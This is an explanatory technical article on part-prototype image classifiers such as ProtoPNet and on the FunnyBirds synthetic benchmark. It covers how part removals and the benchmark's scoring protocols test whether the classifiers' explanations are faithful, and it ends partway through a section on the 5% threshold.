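# Synthetic part-controlled image benchmarks for testing part-prototype classifiers

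## How part-prototype classifiers work and why their explanations need testing

A part-prototype classifier scores each class by how strongly patches of an image resemble learned prototypes. A prototype is a feature vector (a list of numbers describing visual content), normally shown to the user as a patch cut from a training photograph. With the label "red-bellied woodpecker", for example, the classifier displays the bird's head next to a woodpecker head from the training set, its wing next to a wing from the training set, and a number for each match. Researchers built these models as an alternative to ordinary deep networks, which give no reasons for their outputs. Synthetic part-controlled benchmarks test whether the output really depends on the displayed patches. Their images are made with a 3D renderer, so an experimenter can render the same object with and without one part and compare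 the classifier's responses.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the design in *This Looks Like That*. They called it ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Most later part-prototype classifiers are modifications of it.

### From image to class score

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image layer after layer. The network turns a 224 × 224 pixel bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

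A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues give each class ten of them, which makes 2,000 for the birds. For every prototype the network computes the squared distance $d^2$ to each of the 49 cell vectors and converts it into a similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is close to 0 when the distance is large and rises steeply as the distance shrinks. The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map. Only the largest score is used in the rest of the computation, so the result depends on how good the best match is but not on where it lies in the image.

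Each class then receives a weighted sum of these maxima:

$$z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\max_{\text{cells}} s_j$$

This raw score $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and softmax normalises the logits into probabilities. The weight $w_{kj}$ starts at 1 if prototype $j$ belongs to class $k$ and at −0.5 if it belongs to another class.

In the woodpecker example, the head matches a head prototype with a score of 6.499 and the wing matches a wing prototype with 4.392. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. The wing is roughly three times as far from its prototype as the head is from its own, but its score is only a third lower.

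Training has three stages. Chen and colleagues first adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Besides penalizing wrong answers, the objective encourages each training image to have at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class and all its cells to be far from the prototypes of other classes. After this stage, a prototype is a point in feature space with no corresponding picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class, which makes the prototype identical to the features at one place in one image. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged as long as the prototypes move little and the two highest logits are far enough apart.

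The last stage readjusts the weights $w_{kj}$ and pushes the negative ones towards zero, to reduce reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B". On cropped bird photographs, adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it for two of the six base networks.

### From similarity map to bounding box

ProtoPNet converts the 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores into a region of pixels that a user can interpret. The code enlarges this similarity map to the size of the image by cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 original ones. It then keeps the pixels at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map and draws the smallest bounding box that encloses them, which marks the patch the user sees. The code applies the same steps to the training photograph behind a prototype to produce the picture of the prototype.

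The percentile is calculated within each map, so there is always a box, even when the prototype matches nothing in the image well. Five per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, enough to fill a square 50 pixels wide. If those pixels lie in separate clumps, the box also covers everything between them. The threshold varies between papers. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) uses the 90th percentile, which gives larger boxes.

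Chen and colleagues claim that ProtoPNet's explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". This is true by construction for the similarity scores, because the logit is a weighted sum of them. But no step in the classifier takes the box as input, so saying that the pixels inside the box produced the score is an additional claim about the convolutional layers. Part-removal tests examine that claim. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) point out that the original paper does not justify the enlargement step or the 5% cut-off.

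### How far a feature reaches

The claim can fail because a deep feature at one location may draw on distant pixels. A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it. A filter in the first layer covers only a few pixels, but each later layer combines neighbouring outputs of the layer before, so the receptive field grows with depth. Carmichael and colleagues found that, for most of the networks used in this line of work, the average receptive field at the final grid is 100% of the image. The lowest figure, for VGG19, is about 70%. Every cell vector therefore depends on all or most of the photograph, while the box marks about a twentieth of it as the match.

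Placing the box also relies on the assumption that the upper-left cell of the grid describes the upper-left corner of the image. Carmichael and colleagues observe that this correspondence would break if a network transposed its grid internally. The display procedure would then draw boxes in the wrong places. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, noticed that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it. Several successors, including ProtoPool and TesNet, inherit that code.

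Sacha and colleagues defined spatial alignment by how much a prototype's similarity map can change when the image is altered only outside that prototype's most strongly activated pixels. The explanation is spatially aligned if the largest possible change is zero. In practice, they could lower the prototype's score or move its box by altering only pixels outside the box.

However, a receptive field only determines which pixels *can* matter, not how much they do. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence inside the field follows a roughly Gaussian curve, and only a fraction of the field has much influence. A box around the best-matching cell could therefore be approximately right in many images, but this isn't guaranteed, and how wrong the boxes are has to be measured. A designer can restore the guarantee by using a network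 whose cells each depend on only a small patch, as the model in *This actually looks like that* (2024) does.

Many newer part-prototype classifiers replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called self-attention to let the features of each patch draw on all the others. The Gaussian argument does not apply to these models. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) fed each displayed region through such a network without the rest of the picture. The accuracy of a transformer-based ProtoPNet on the bird photographs fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network had not been trained on isolated regions, so the result after they retrained its last layers under the same restriction is more informative. Accuracy was then 54.3%, still almost 29 points below the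 original.

### Faithful or merely plausible

A box on a woodpecker's head is a plausible explanation of a classifier's decision because a birdwatcher would look there too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose terms are now used well beyond that field, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since nothing about it prompts anyone to check.

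The opposite error also occurs with prototypes. Xu-Darme and colleagues show a case from ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where the displayed patches suggest that the model is comparing tree branches in the background. More precise methods show that the bird also contributed to the match. A user who trusted the patches would have thought the model was much more biased towards background than it was, if it was biased at all.

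Asking people whether an explanation looks sensible measures plausibility but cannot measure faithfulness, because people do not know what the network computed. Researchers in this field usually assess faithfulness indirectly, by checking whether what an explanation identifies as important matches what changes the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that all tests of faithfulness are proxies with their own assumptions, and that their results can vary across models and tasks.

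### Explaining a network from outside

The same question arises for post-hoc explanation methods, a much larger family of techniques that explain an already trained network without changing its design. For images, the result is usually an attribution map, a heat map that gives each pixel a share of the responsibility for a prediction. Some methods use gradients, the rates at which the logit changes as a pixel or an internal feature changes. Integrated Gradients accumulates these rates along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses them to weight the network's last feature grid, then enlarges the result to image size, much as ProtoPNet does with its similarity maps. LIME instead switches regions of the image on and off and estimates from the outputs how much each region contributes.

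Chen and colleagues contrasted ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods, which do not take part in the decision they explain. ProtoPNet's prototypes and their scores do take part in the decision, but the software computes the bounding box afterwards, so the box can be wrong in the same way as any heat map. It therefore makes sense to put both kinds of explanation through the same test.

### What goes wrong when pixels go black

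The natural test is to delete what the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. For a photograph, this usually means covering pixels with black, grey or noise, or blurring them. But a photograph with a blacked-out region resembles nothing in the training data. If the logit drops, the experimenter cannot tell from the drop alone whether the network lost evidence it was using or responded to the blacked-out region.

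Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm and passed it to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network gave a wrong answer, such as crossword puzzle or jigsaw puzzle, whether they removed the most relevant patches, the least relevant ones or a random selection. Across many images with half of the area blacked out, predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze and carton, evidently because the network was classifying the pattern of squares.

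This undermines the deletion test. Jain and colleagues deleted the regions that LIME had marked as important for ResNet-50, those marked for another copy of the network, those marked for a network of a different type, and regions chosen at random. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. A test that cannot distinguish an explanation of the right network from a random one does not measure faithfulness. In one image from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), masking only the background reduced the score for a car by almost 100%, to 0.003, even though the car was still in full view. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) adds that such tests often rank poor maps above good ones, depending on how many pixels the experimenter alters.

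Several repairs exist, but each has a drawback. Xu-Darme and colleagues delete at most 2% of the image, which keeps it close to a normal photograph but is too little to remove a part as large as a wing. Vision transformers allow an experimenter to drop patches from the input altogether, which largely solved the problem in experiments by Jain and colleagues, but convolutional networks need a complete image. Retraining the network on images with random patches blacked out also helped, but the retrained network is different from the one the experimenter set out to test. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but because it generates what is likely to appear there, it will probably put a beak back on a bird whose beak was removed.

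In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) render cartoon-like birds from separate 3D parts instead of using photographs. To remove a beak, they render the scene again without it, so the image shows the body and background behind the beak rather than a hole. They also include birds with missing parts in the training set. If the logit falls when the beak is removed, it is therefore much less likely to be because the classifier has never seen such an image.

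## How the FunnyBirds dataset is built and what removing a part measures

Every FunnyBird has a body and five removable parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, for a total of 26 parts, each with a set shape and colour. One part from each group makes a complete bird, so there are 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 possible birds. The researchers chose 50 of these at random as the classes, so each class is defined only by its five parts.

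Hesse and colleagues wanted parts that people would mention when explaining how they recognised a bird. They made the parts as small as they could while ensuring that each had its own everyday name and was attached directly to the body. This direct attachment means that removing one part never leaves another floating. The body is the same for all classes and is never removed. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one can't turn it into a complete bird of another class.

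### From parts to images

To produce an image, the software starts with the neutral body, attaches the parts of the chosen class, scatters random objects in the background, and varies the light and the viewpoint. Hesse and colleagues built the parts in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and rendered them with toon shading, which gives the birds flat, cartoon-like colours. The dataset has 50,000 training images (1,000 per class) and 500 test images (10 per class).

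For each image, the renderer also produces a mask that records which pixels belong to which part. An experimenter can use the masks to measure how much of an attribution map falls on the beak, or to check which parts lie inside a prototype's bounding box. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which splits prototypes that mix several visual concepts, uses the masks to check the splits without asking people to judge them.

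Hesse and colleagues had a human expert classify the test images, and the expert got 97.4% right, so the images contain enough information for the task. When they removed all five parts, classification was no better than chance (2% with 50 classes), so the background and body contain no information about the class. They also repeated part of their evaluation with 2,500 test images instead of 500. Across the six combinations of network and explanation method they tested, the summary score for explanation quality changed by at most 0.009, although one of its components changed by 0.106.

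### Training on incomplete birds

Hesse and colleagues edit half of the training images, taking away anything from none to all five of the parts at random.

An incomplete bird may fit more than one class. If six classes have a particular tail, a picture that shows only the tail could belong to any of them, and it would be wrong to punish the network for failing to pick the one from which the picture came. The training scheme counts every class that has all the remaining parts as correct. Write $K$ for the set of these classes and $p_k$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The training loss for the image is then

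$$L = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\log p_k$$

which is the usual classification penalty averaged over the compatible classes. It is smallest when the network divides its probability equally among them. For the bird with only a tail, that means one sixth each, and for a bird with no parts at all it means 2% for each of the 50 classes. If only one class fits what is left, the loss is the same as for a complete bird, and training pushes the network towards full certainty.

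The network has therefore trained on thousands of images of incomplete birds before the test and has learned what to output for them. This removes most of the ambiguity that Jain and colleagues found with blacked-out photographs.

Rendering a FunnyBird again without its tail also avoids leaving the tail's outline in the image. If the tail is instead painted black using its mask, the shape of the patch may be enough to tell which of the nine tails it was. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, warn that masks that follow the content of an image can add information in this way when they are supposed to delete it.

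### What "ground-truth importance" refers to

The measurement itself is a subtraction. Let $f(x)$ be the logit of the bird's class for the complete image $x$, and $f(x\setminus j)$ the logit for the same scene without part $j$. The logit drop for that part is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x\setminus j)$$

Each test bird yields five such drops. In an example from Computer Vision News (2023), the model's output for a bird falls further without the beak than without the feet, so the beak is the more important part for that bird. An explanation method should also assign the beak higher importance than the feet. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses these drops as the standard reference for this comparison.

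Hesse and colleagues call the drops "ground-truth" importances, in quotation marks. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two kinds of ground truth in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which extends the FunnyBirds method to silhouettes, time series and tables. Ground truth about the data comes from the designers, who decided that the five parts determine the class. Ground truth about the model is whatever changes its output, even if the network has picked up a cue that it ought to ignore. The logit drops measure the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this kind of ground truth exists even for a bad classifier. One of theirs reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of only 0.63, and they could still measure how its output responded to each removal.

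Knowing what is in an image is not enough to know what a model uses to classify it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that ground-truth explanations are ill-defined for photographs, because a trained network may rely on shortcuts that nobody anticipated. Its own test images show simple shapes on crowded backgrounds, and it assumes the network looks at the shapes. Removing a part makes that assumption unnecessary because it measures the network's response directly.

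Hesse and colleagues justify the phrase by arguing that an explanation is supposed to approximate the network's causal structure, meaning what in the input causes what in the output. They argue that the way to find this structure is to change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and observe the result.

So far the argument is sound, and it needs no assumption about how the network works. That removing this bird's tail lowers the logit by 3 while the other four parts stay in place is a causal fact about the network. The assumption comes in when five facts of this kind become *the* importances of the five parts. They would be a full description if the logit were a sum with one term for each part:

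$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j} g_j\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $b$ covers the body and the background. In such a network, the tail contributes the same amount whether or not the wings are present, and the five drops from removing single parts predict the effect of removing any group of parts.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model of this kind, which handles each part separately, and that the real network may not work that way. They argue that some simplification is unavoidable because the exact causal structure is the network itself, which nobody can understand. They add that most explanation methods give one number per feature, so testing explanations of combinations would be premature. In the 2024 paper, they more cautiously accept that there is no single correct answer to how simple the approximation should be.

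### Most birds can lose a part and still be identifiable

The importance of the assumption depends on how much the parts' information overlaps. It overlaps heavily because only 50 of the 2,592 possible part combinations are used as classes, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

For any one bird, we can treat the other 49 classes as a random draw from the remaining 2,591 combinations. Without its tail, the bird matches 8 other combinations, which have the same beak, eyes, feet and wings but a different tail. The expected number of other classes among those 8 is 49 × 8 / 2,591, or about 0.15. The expected number is even smaller when any other part is removed.

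| Removed | Other combinations that still fit | Expected number of other classes that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 8 | 0.15 |
| Wings | 5 | 0.09 |
| Beak | 3 | 0.06 |
| Feet | 3 | 0.06 |
| Eyes | 2 | 0.04 |
| Tail and wings | 53 | 1.00 |

A bird without a tail is ambiguous in only about one class out of seven, and a bird without eyes in about one out of 27. For roughly two thirds of the classes, no single removal makes the bird ambiguous at all. (These are averages over possible draws. The 50 classes that Hesse and colleagues actually drew may do slightly better or worse.)

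So in most cases the task does not require any particular part. One network could identify a species from its tail and wings and barely use the beak, while another relied on the beak, feet and eyes, and both could classify every complete bird correctly. Removing the tail would lower the logit a lot in the first network and hardly at all in the second. The logit drop is therefore useful for measuring how a particular network weights overlapping cues, but a large drop for the tail doesn't mean that the species can't be recognised without it.

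When the four remaining parts fit only one class, the training loss is lowest if the network is fully certain of that class, so a well-trained network should still give the right answer. But the logit can fall. Suppose it is 20 for the correct class and 0 for the other 49, and removing the tail lowers it to 15. The experimenter records a drop of a quarter, but the probability of the correct class stays above 99.99%. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so if the removal lowered all 50 by the same amount, the probabilities would not change, but the experimenter would still record a drop. In these cases the test measures a change in how strongly the network supports its decision, even though the decision stays the same.

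The colour and shape of a single part also carry overlapping information about the class. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and found that 47 of the 50 classes still had distinguishable shapes. A ResNet-50 reached an F1 score of 0.89 on the silhouettes. Much of the class information in the original images' colours is therefore also available from the outline. Removing the wings removes both their colour and their shape, so we cannot tell from the logit drop which of the two the network was using.

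### When either of two parts is enough

A small example shows the problem with removing one part at a time. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs that outputs 1 when either or both are on. When both are on, switching off either one alone leaves the output at 1.

In this example, the two inputs are a bird's tail and wings. The table compares this OR rule with a network that adds the two inputs and with one that requires both.

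| Output | Parts add up | Either is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail and wings present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail removed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wings removed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Drop when both go together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks depend on the tail and wings to the same extent, because each loses its whole output when both are removed. Removing only one of the parts does not change the OR network's output, so judged by single removals, neither part appears to matter. In the AND network, removing either part eliminates the whole output, so the two drops add up to twice that output. The single drops add up to the correct total only in the network that sums the parts' contributions.

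This can reverse a ranking. For example, a logit might increase by 6 if the bird has the right tail, the right wings or both, and by 1 more if it has the right beak. Removing only the tail or only the wings doesn't change the logit, while removing the beak lowers it by 1, so the beak ranks first. An explanation that assigned 3 points each to the tail and wings and 1 to the beak would describe this network rather well, but it would have the worst possible rank agreement with the logit drops.

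Researchers disagree about how to explain the OR case correctly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), the survey from which Hesse and colleagues take their single-removal test, describes a requirement that a feature get zero importance if omitting it has no effect, which would give both parts zero. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs pairs of image features that behave like the OR example in a real network and holds that an explanation should credit the two equally. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calls more broadly for interchangeable scores for any two features that carry the same information.

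The last demand is too strong for a test of faithfulness. If the tail and wings carry the same information but the network uses only the tail, an explanation that credits both is wrong about the network. The demand for equal credit in *Do Explanations Explain?* doesn't have this problem, because the network there responds to either feature. An explanation that gives both parts zero doesn't show where the output came from.

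### What joint removals would add

Removing the tail and wings together would show that the OR network depends on them. In general, the useful quantity is the drop from removing both parts minus the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, which single removals cannot measure. It is zero if the parts' effects add up, positive if one part can substitute for the other, and negative if each needs the other. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives a similar result for correlated features in linear models: none of the one-at-a-time measures it examines can recover the joint importance of a pair. It recommends removing or shuffling the pair together and then retraining the model.

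FunnyBirds is well suited to testing every combination of removed parts. Each bird has five parts and therefore 32 possible versions, from complete to bare, so the full set for 500 test birds is 16,000 images. Hesse and colleagues have published the rendering code. No further training is necessary, because the training set already includes birds with several parts missing. Some of the benchmark's other scores involve removing a group of parts, but only the group that an explanation selects.

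One can also use all 32 outputs to compute Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over all the orders in which one could attach the parts to the body. In the OR network, the tail adds 1 if it is attached before the wings and 0 if it is attached after them, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and the wings get the same. One of the arguments that Hesse and colleagues give for single removals is that most explanations offer one number per part. Shapley values weaken this argument because they also give one number per part, but take combinations of parts into account.

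Removing several parts at once can make a bird's class ambiguous. When the tail and wings are both removed, the remaining parts fit one other class on average, as the earlier calculation shows, so a fall in the logit is partly a correct response to that ambiguity. An experimenter could restrict the comparison to birds whose remaining parts still fit only one class. This would keep a little over a third of the classes when the tail and wings are removed, and around four fifths when the eyes and feet are removed.

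### Does the training create the behaviour it measures?

One objection to training on incomplete birds is that it changes the networks being studied. A network trained only on complete birds could learn to use only two or three parts. Under the FunnyBirds scheme, any part may be the only one visible, so the network has to learn all five to classify reliably. This probably makes networks rely on more parts than ordinary training would, and it rewards confident predictions when a part is missing.

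This objection matters less for comparing explanation methods than for drawing conclusions about ProtoPNet as people normally train it, on photographs of complete birds. In a comparison, the explanation and the logit drops come from the same trained network, and a faithful explanation should describe that network however it was trained.

In 2024, Hesse and colleagues tried to measure the side effects on photographs by further training ordinary networks on images, half of which had one patch deleted. This changed the probability that a ResNet-50 gave to the correct class by 0.049 on average. The average difference between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, both without the extra training, was 0.133. Accuracy on intact images went from 76.1% to 76.9%. This is good evidence that mild training of this sort changes a network little. But they deleted only one patch in sixteen and started from networks that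 had already learned the task. The FunnyBirds scheme can remove all of a bird's parts, and is used while the network is still learning the classes, so the effect there could well be larger.

### Cartoon birds and photographs

The other common objection is that FunnyBirds are not much like birds. Hesse and colleagues accept that their dataset isn't fully representative of natural images and compare it to a laboratory experiment, which trades realism for control. They also tried a version with real background images and textured parts. They kept the simpler version because, they report, the networks learned to ignore these additions and the results were largely unaffected.

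That is some reassurance, though they give no scores for the realistic version. Better textures and backgrounds also don't change the task. In FunnyBirds, every bird in a class has an identical tail, and the boundary between tail and body is always clear. Real woodpeckers vary with age and sex, and a wing may blend into the back. A network trained on photographs may also use plumage patterns that run across several parts, which a bird assembled from five separate pieces doesn't have. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset of lung nodules, similarly warns that results on it do not transfer directly to real data at the level of what the features mean.

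Hesse and colleagues argue that the test is worthwhile as long as explanation methods have trouble even with these simple birds. This is reasonable for failures, because if a method cannot tell which of five clearly separate parts a network relies on, we have little reason to trust it on a photograph. Success on FunnyBirds is weaker evidence, since photographs may be harder. Failures also need careful interpretation. The parts are fairly small, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, miss some of them.

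They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks made from photographs, and their 2024 paper allows a rough comparison of the two. It gives single-removal scores for 19 explanation methods on FunnyBirds and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Many of the methods are variants of one another, so this is weaker evidence than 19 unrelated methods would provide. Integrated Gradients scored best on FunnyBirds with a black starting image, but another choice did better on photographs.

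## How an explanation is scored against part removals

An experimenter cannot directly compare a network's five logit drops with an explanation of that network, because the explanation comes in another form, such as a heat map or a row of prototypes with boxes. Hesse and colleagues therefore first convert each explanation into statements about the five parts. They then run two tests on the network and six on the explanation, and call all eight "protocols".

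The calculations below use one invented bird. The logit of its class is 10 for the complete image.

| Part | Logit drop after removal | Importance in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Wings | 3.0 | 0.35 |
| Beak | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Feet | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Eyes | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The importances are shares of the explanation's total importance. They add up to 1, so in this example the body and the background have zero importance.

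### Turning an explanation into part importances

An interface function turns any kind of explanation into information about parts. FunnyBirds has two. PI gives each part a number, its part importance, and P gives the set of parts that count as important.

For an attribution map, PI is the sum of the pixel values inside the part's mask. Hesse's team widens the mask by two pixels on each side to include the part's edges. P contains every part whose importance exceeds t per cent of the map's total. This works well for maps with only positive values. Integrated Gradients also produces negative values, and if these nearly cancel the positive ones, the total is close to zero and P includes almost any part with a positive sum.

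LIME returns a binary map in which each region is either marked or unmarked. PI does not exist for such a map. A part belongs to P if LIME marks at least t per cent of its pixels.

Prototypes need more steps. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, spell out the default calculation:

1. Take every prototype that belongs to the class and draw its bounding box on the test image.
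2. Fill the box with one value, the prototype's highest similarity score multiplied by its weight for the class. Everything outside the box is zero.
3. Add the filled boxes together and treat the result as an attribution map, so that PI is again a sum over each part's pixels.
4. Put a part into P if at least t per cent of its pixels lie inside any of the boxes.

Every pixel in the box gets the same value, which favours large parts over small ones. Suppose a prototype matches the beak with a score of 4 and a weight of 1, and its box contains 50 pixels of beak and 300 pixels of wing. The beak then receives 200 and the wings receive 1,200. P does not depend on the strength of the match, so a box around a very poor match counts as much as a box around a perfect one. Opłatek and colleagues object to the boxes and add up the similarity maps instead.

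Hesse and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct way to write an interface function and call comparisons between different kinds of explanation "not absolutely fair". They defend the approach by arguing that finding and ranking the important regions is a basic requirement for any explanation.

The threshold t is also measured differently for different explanations. For an attribution map it is a share of the total attribution, while for LIME and for prototypes it is a share of a part's area. The software automatically chooses the value that best balances the tests for missing parts against the test for superfluous ones. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* gives the search range as 1% to 50%. Because the same tests then score the explanation, the published scores show each method at a favourable threshold. Someone looking at a heat map has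 no such threshold for deciding which parts it highlights.

### Two checks on the network

A very simple network may be easy to explain because it does very little. Accuracy guards against this. With $\hat f(x_n)$ for the class that the network predicts for image $n$, $c_n$ for the correct class, and square brackets that equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\hat f(x_n)=c_n\big]$$

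A network that responds to the entire image would also be easy to explain, since a map that highlights everything would be right. Background independence (BI) is the share of background objects that the experimenter can remove without lowering the logit by 5% or more:

$$BI = \frac{1}{NB}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{b}\big[f(x_n)-f(x_n\setminus b) < 0.05\,|f(x_n)|\big]$$

Here $b$ runs over the background objects and $B$ is their average number per image. The formula counts only drops in the logit, so if removing a green cube raises the logit by 3, the cube counts as unimportant even though the network is clearly sensitive to it. BI also removes one object at a time, so ten objects that each account for 4% of the logit would all count as unimportant. These gaps are probably harmless in FunnyBirds, where a bird stripped of its parts can be classified only by guessing, but they would matter in a dataset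 with informative backgrounds.

Neither check enters the summary score. They tell a reader whether the summary score is worth looking at.

### Does the explanation mark the right parts?

Four protocols use P. Three of them look for important parts that the explanation missed, and distractibility looks for unimportant parts that it included.

**Controlled synthetic data check (CSDC).** This protocol asks whether the explanation covers a set of parts that is enough to identify the class. The dataset's designers know these sufficient part sets because they know all 50 classes. If $P_n$ is the set of parts that the explanation marks in image $n$, and $S_{n,1}, S_{n,2}, \dots$ are the sufficient part sets for its class, then

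$$CSDC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_i \frac{|P_n\cap S_{n,i}|}{|S_{n,i}|}$$

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, describe the sufficient part sets as minimal, meaning that they contain no unnecessary parts. This affects the score. If the tail and wings are enough to identify a bird, an explanation that marks the tail and beak scores 1/2 because it includes one of the two parts. If the set of tail, wings and beak also counted as sufficient, the same explanation would score 2/3.

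Hesse and colleagues leave out misclassified images and reason that a network with almost perfect accuracy must use at least one sufficient part set. But the formula scores an explanation against whichever sufficient set gives it the highest score, which may not be the set the network uses. If the beak, feet and eyes are enough to identify a bird, and so are the tail and wings, an explanation that marks the first three gets the full score even if the network uses only the tail and wings. CSDC therefore checks an explanation against the rules of the dataset, so the other protocols have to check it against the network.

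**Preservation check (PC).** If the marked parts are what the network needs, it should still predict the same class when they are the only parts left:

$$PC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\hat f(x_n \text{ with only } P_n)=\hat f(x_n)\big]$$

**Deletion check (DC).** Conversely, removing all the marked parts should change the prediction:

$$DC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\hat f(x_n \text{ without } P_n)\neq\hat f(x_n)\big]$$

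An explanation can fail DC by chance. If the experimenter removes the tail, wings and beak, an average of about four other classes will share the remaining feet and eyes. A well-trained network gives all five candidates nearly the same probability, so roughly one time in five the original class will score slightly higher than the others and the explanation will fail the check even if it is correct.

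**Distractibility (D).** An explanation could satisfy the three protocols above by marking everything. D measures how many of the unimportant parts it leaves unmarked. A part is unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%. Writing $U_n$ for the set of these parts,

$$D = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|P_n\cap U_n|}{|U_n|}$$

For the example bird, 5% of the logit is 0.5. The feet (0.4) and eyes (0.1) fall below this, so $U$ contains those two parts. At a threshold $t$ of 15%, $P$ contains the wings, tail and beak. None of them is in $U$, so $D$ is 1. Lowering $t$ to 8% adds the eyes, whose importance is 0.10, to $P$. $P$ now contains one of the two unimportant parts, so $D$ falls to 0.5.

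The table shows all four protocols at different values of t. It applies when the tail and wings together identify the class, which should be true of about two classes in five, and when the network answers correctly whenever the visible parts fit only one class.

| Threshold t | Parts in P | CSDC | PC | DC | D | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Wings | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 15% | Wings, tail, beak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
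| 8% | Wings, tail, beak, eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4% | All five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column is the completeness score (Com.), which combines the four:

$$Com = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{CSDC+PC+DC}{3}+D\right)$$

Hesse and colleagues give D half the weight in the completeness score and each of the other three a sixth. Opłatek and colleagues instead describe completeness as the average of all four. For Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, they report 0.75, 0.67 and 0.68 for the three protocols, 0.91 for D, and 0.81 for completeness. The formula above gives 0.805 for these values, while a plain average would give 0.75. Elisha and colleagues also use the original formula.

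D has the same problem with parts that can stand in for each other. In the OR network from the previous section, it classes both the tail and the wings as unimportant. An explanation that correctly marks the tail and wings as important therefore does well on PC and DC, which remove parts in groups, but loses points on D.

It is also not entirely clear whether D counts background objects as well as bird parts. Hesse and colleagues write that they remove each of both to find the unimportant ones, but later restatements of the protocol mention only parts. If background objects count, a cluttered background reduces the penalty for each part marked by mistake. Suppose the example image has eight background objects, all unimportant and unmarked. There are now ten unimportant items instead of two, so marking the eyes by mistake lowers D by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

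### The 5% rule depends on an arbitrary number

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all 50 logits changes neither the probabilities nor the logit drops, but it does change the value of 5% of the logit.

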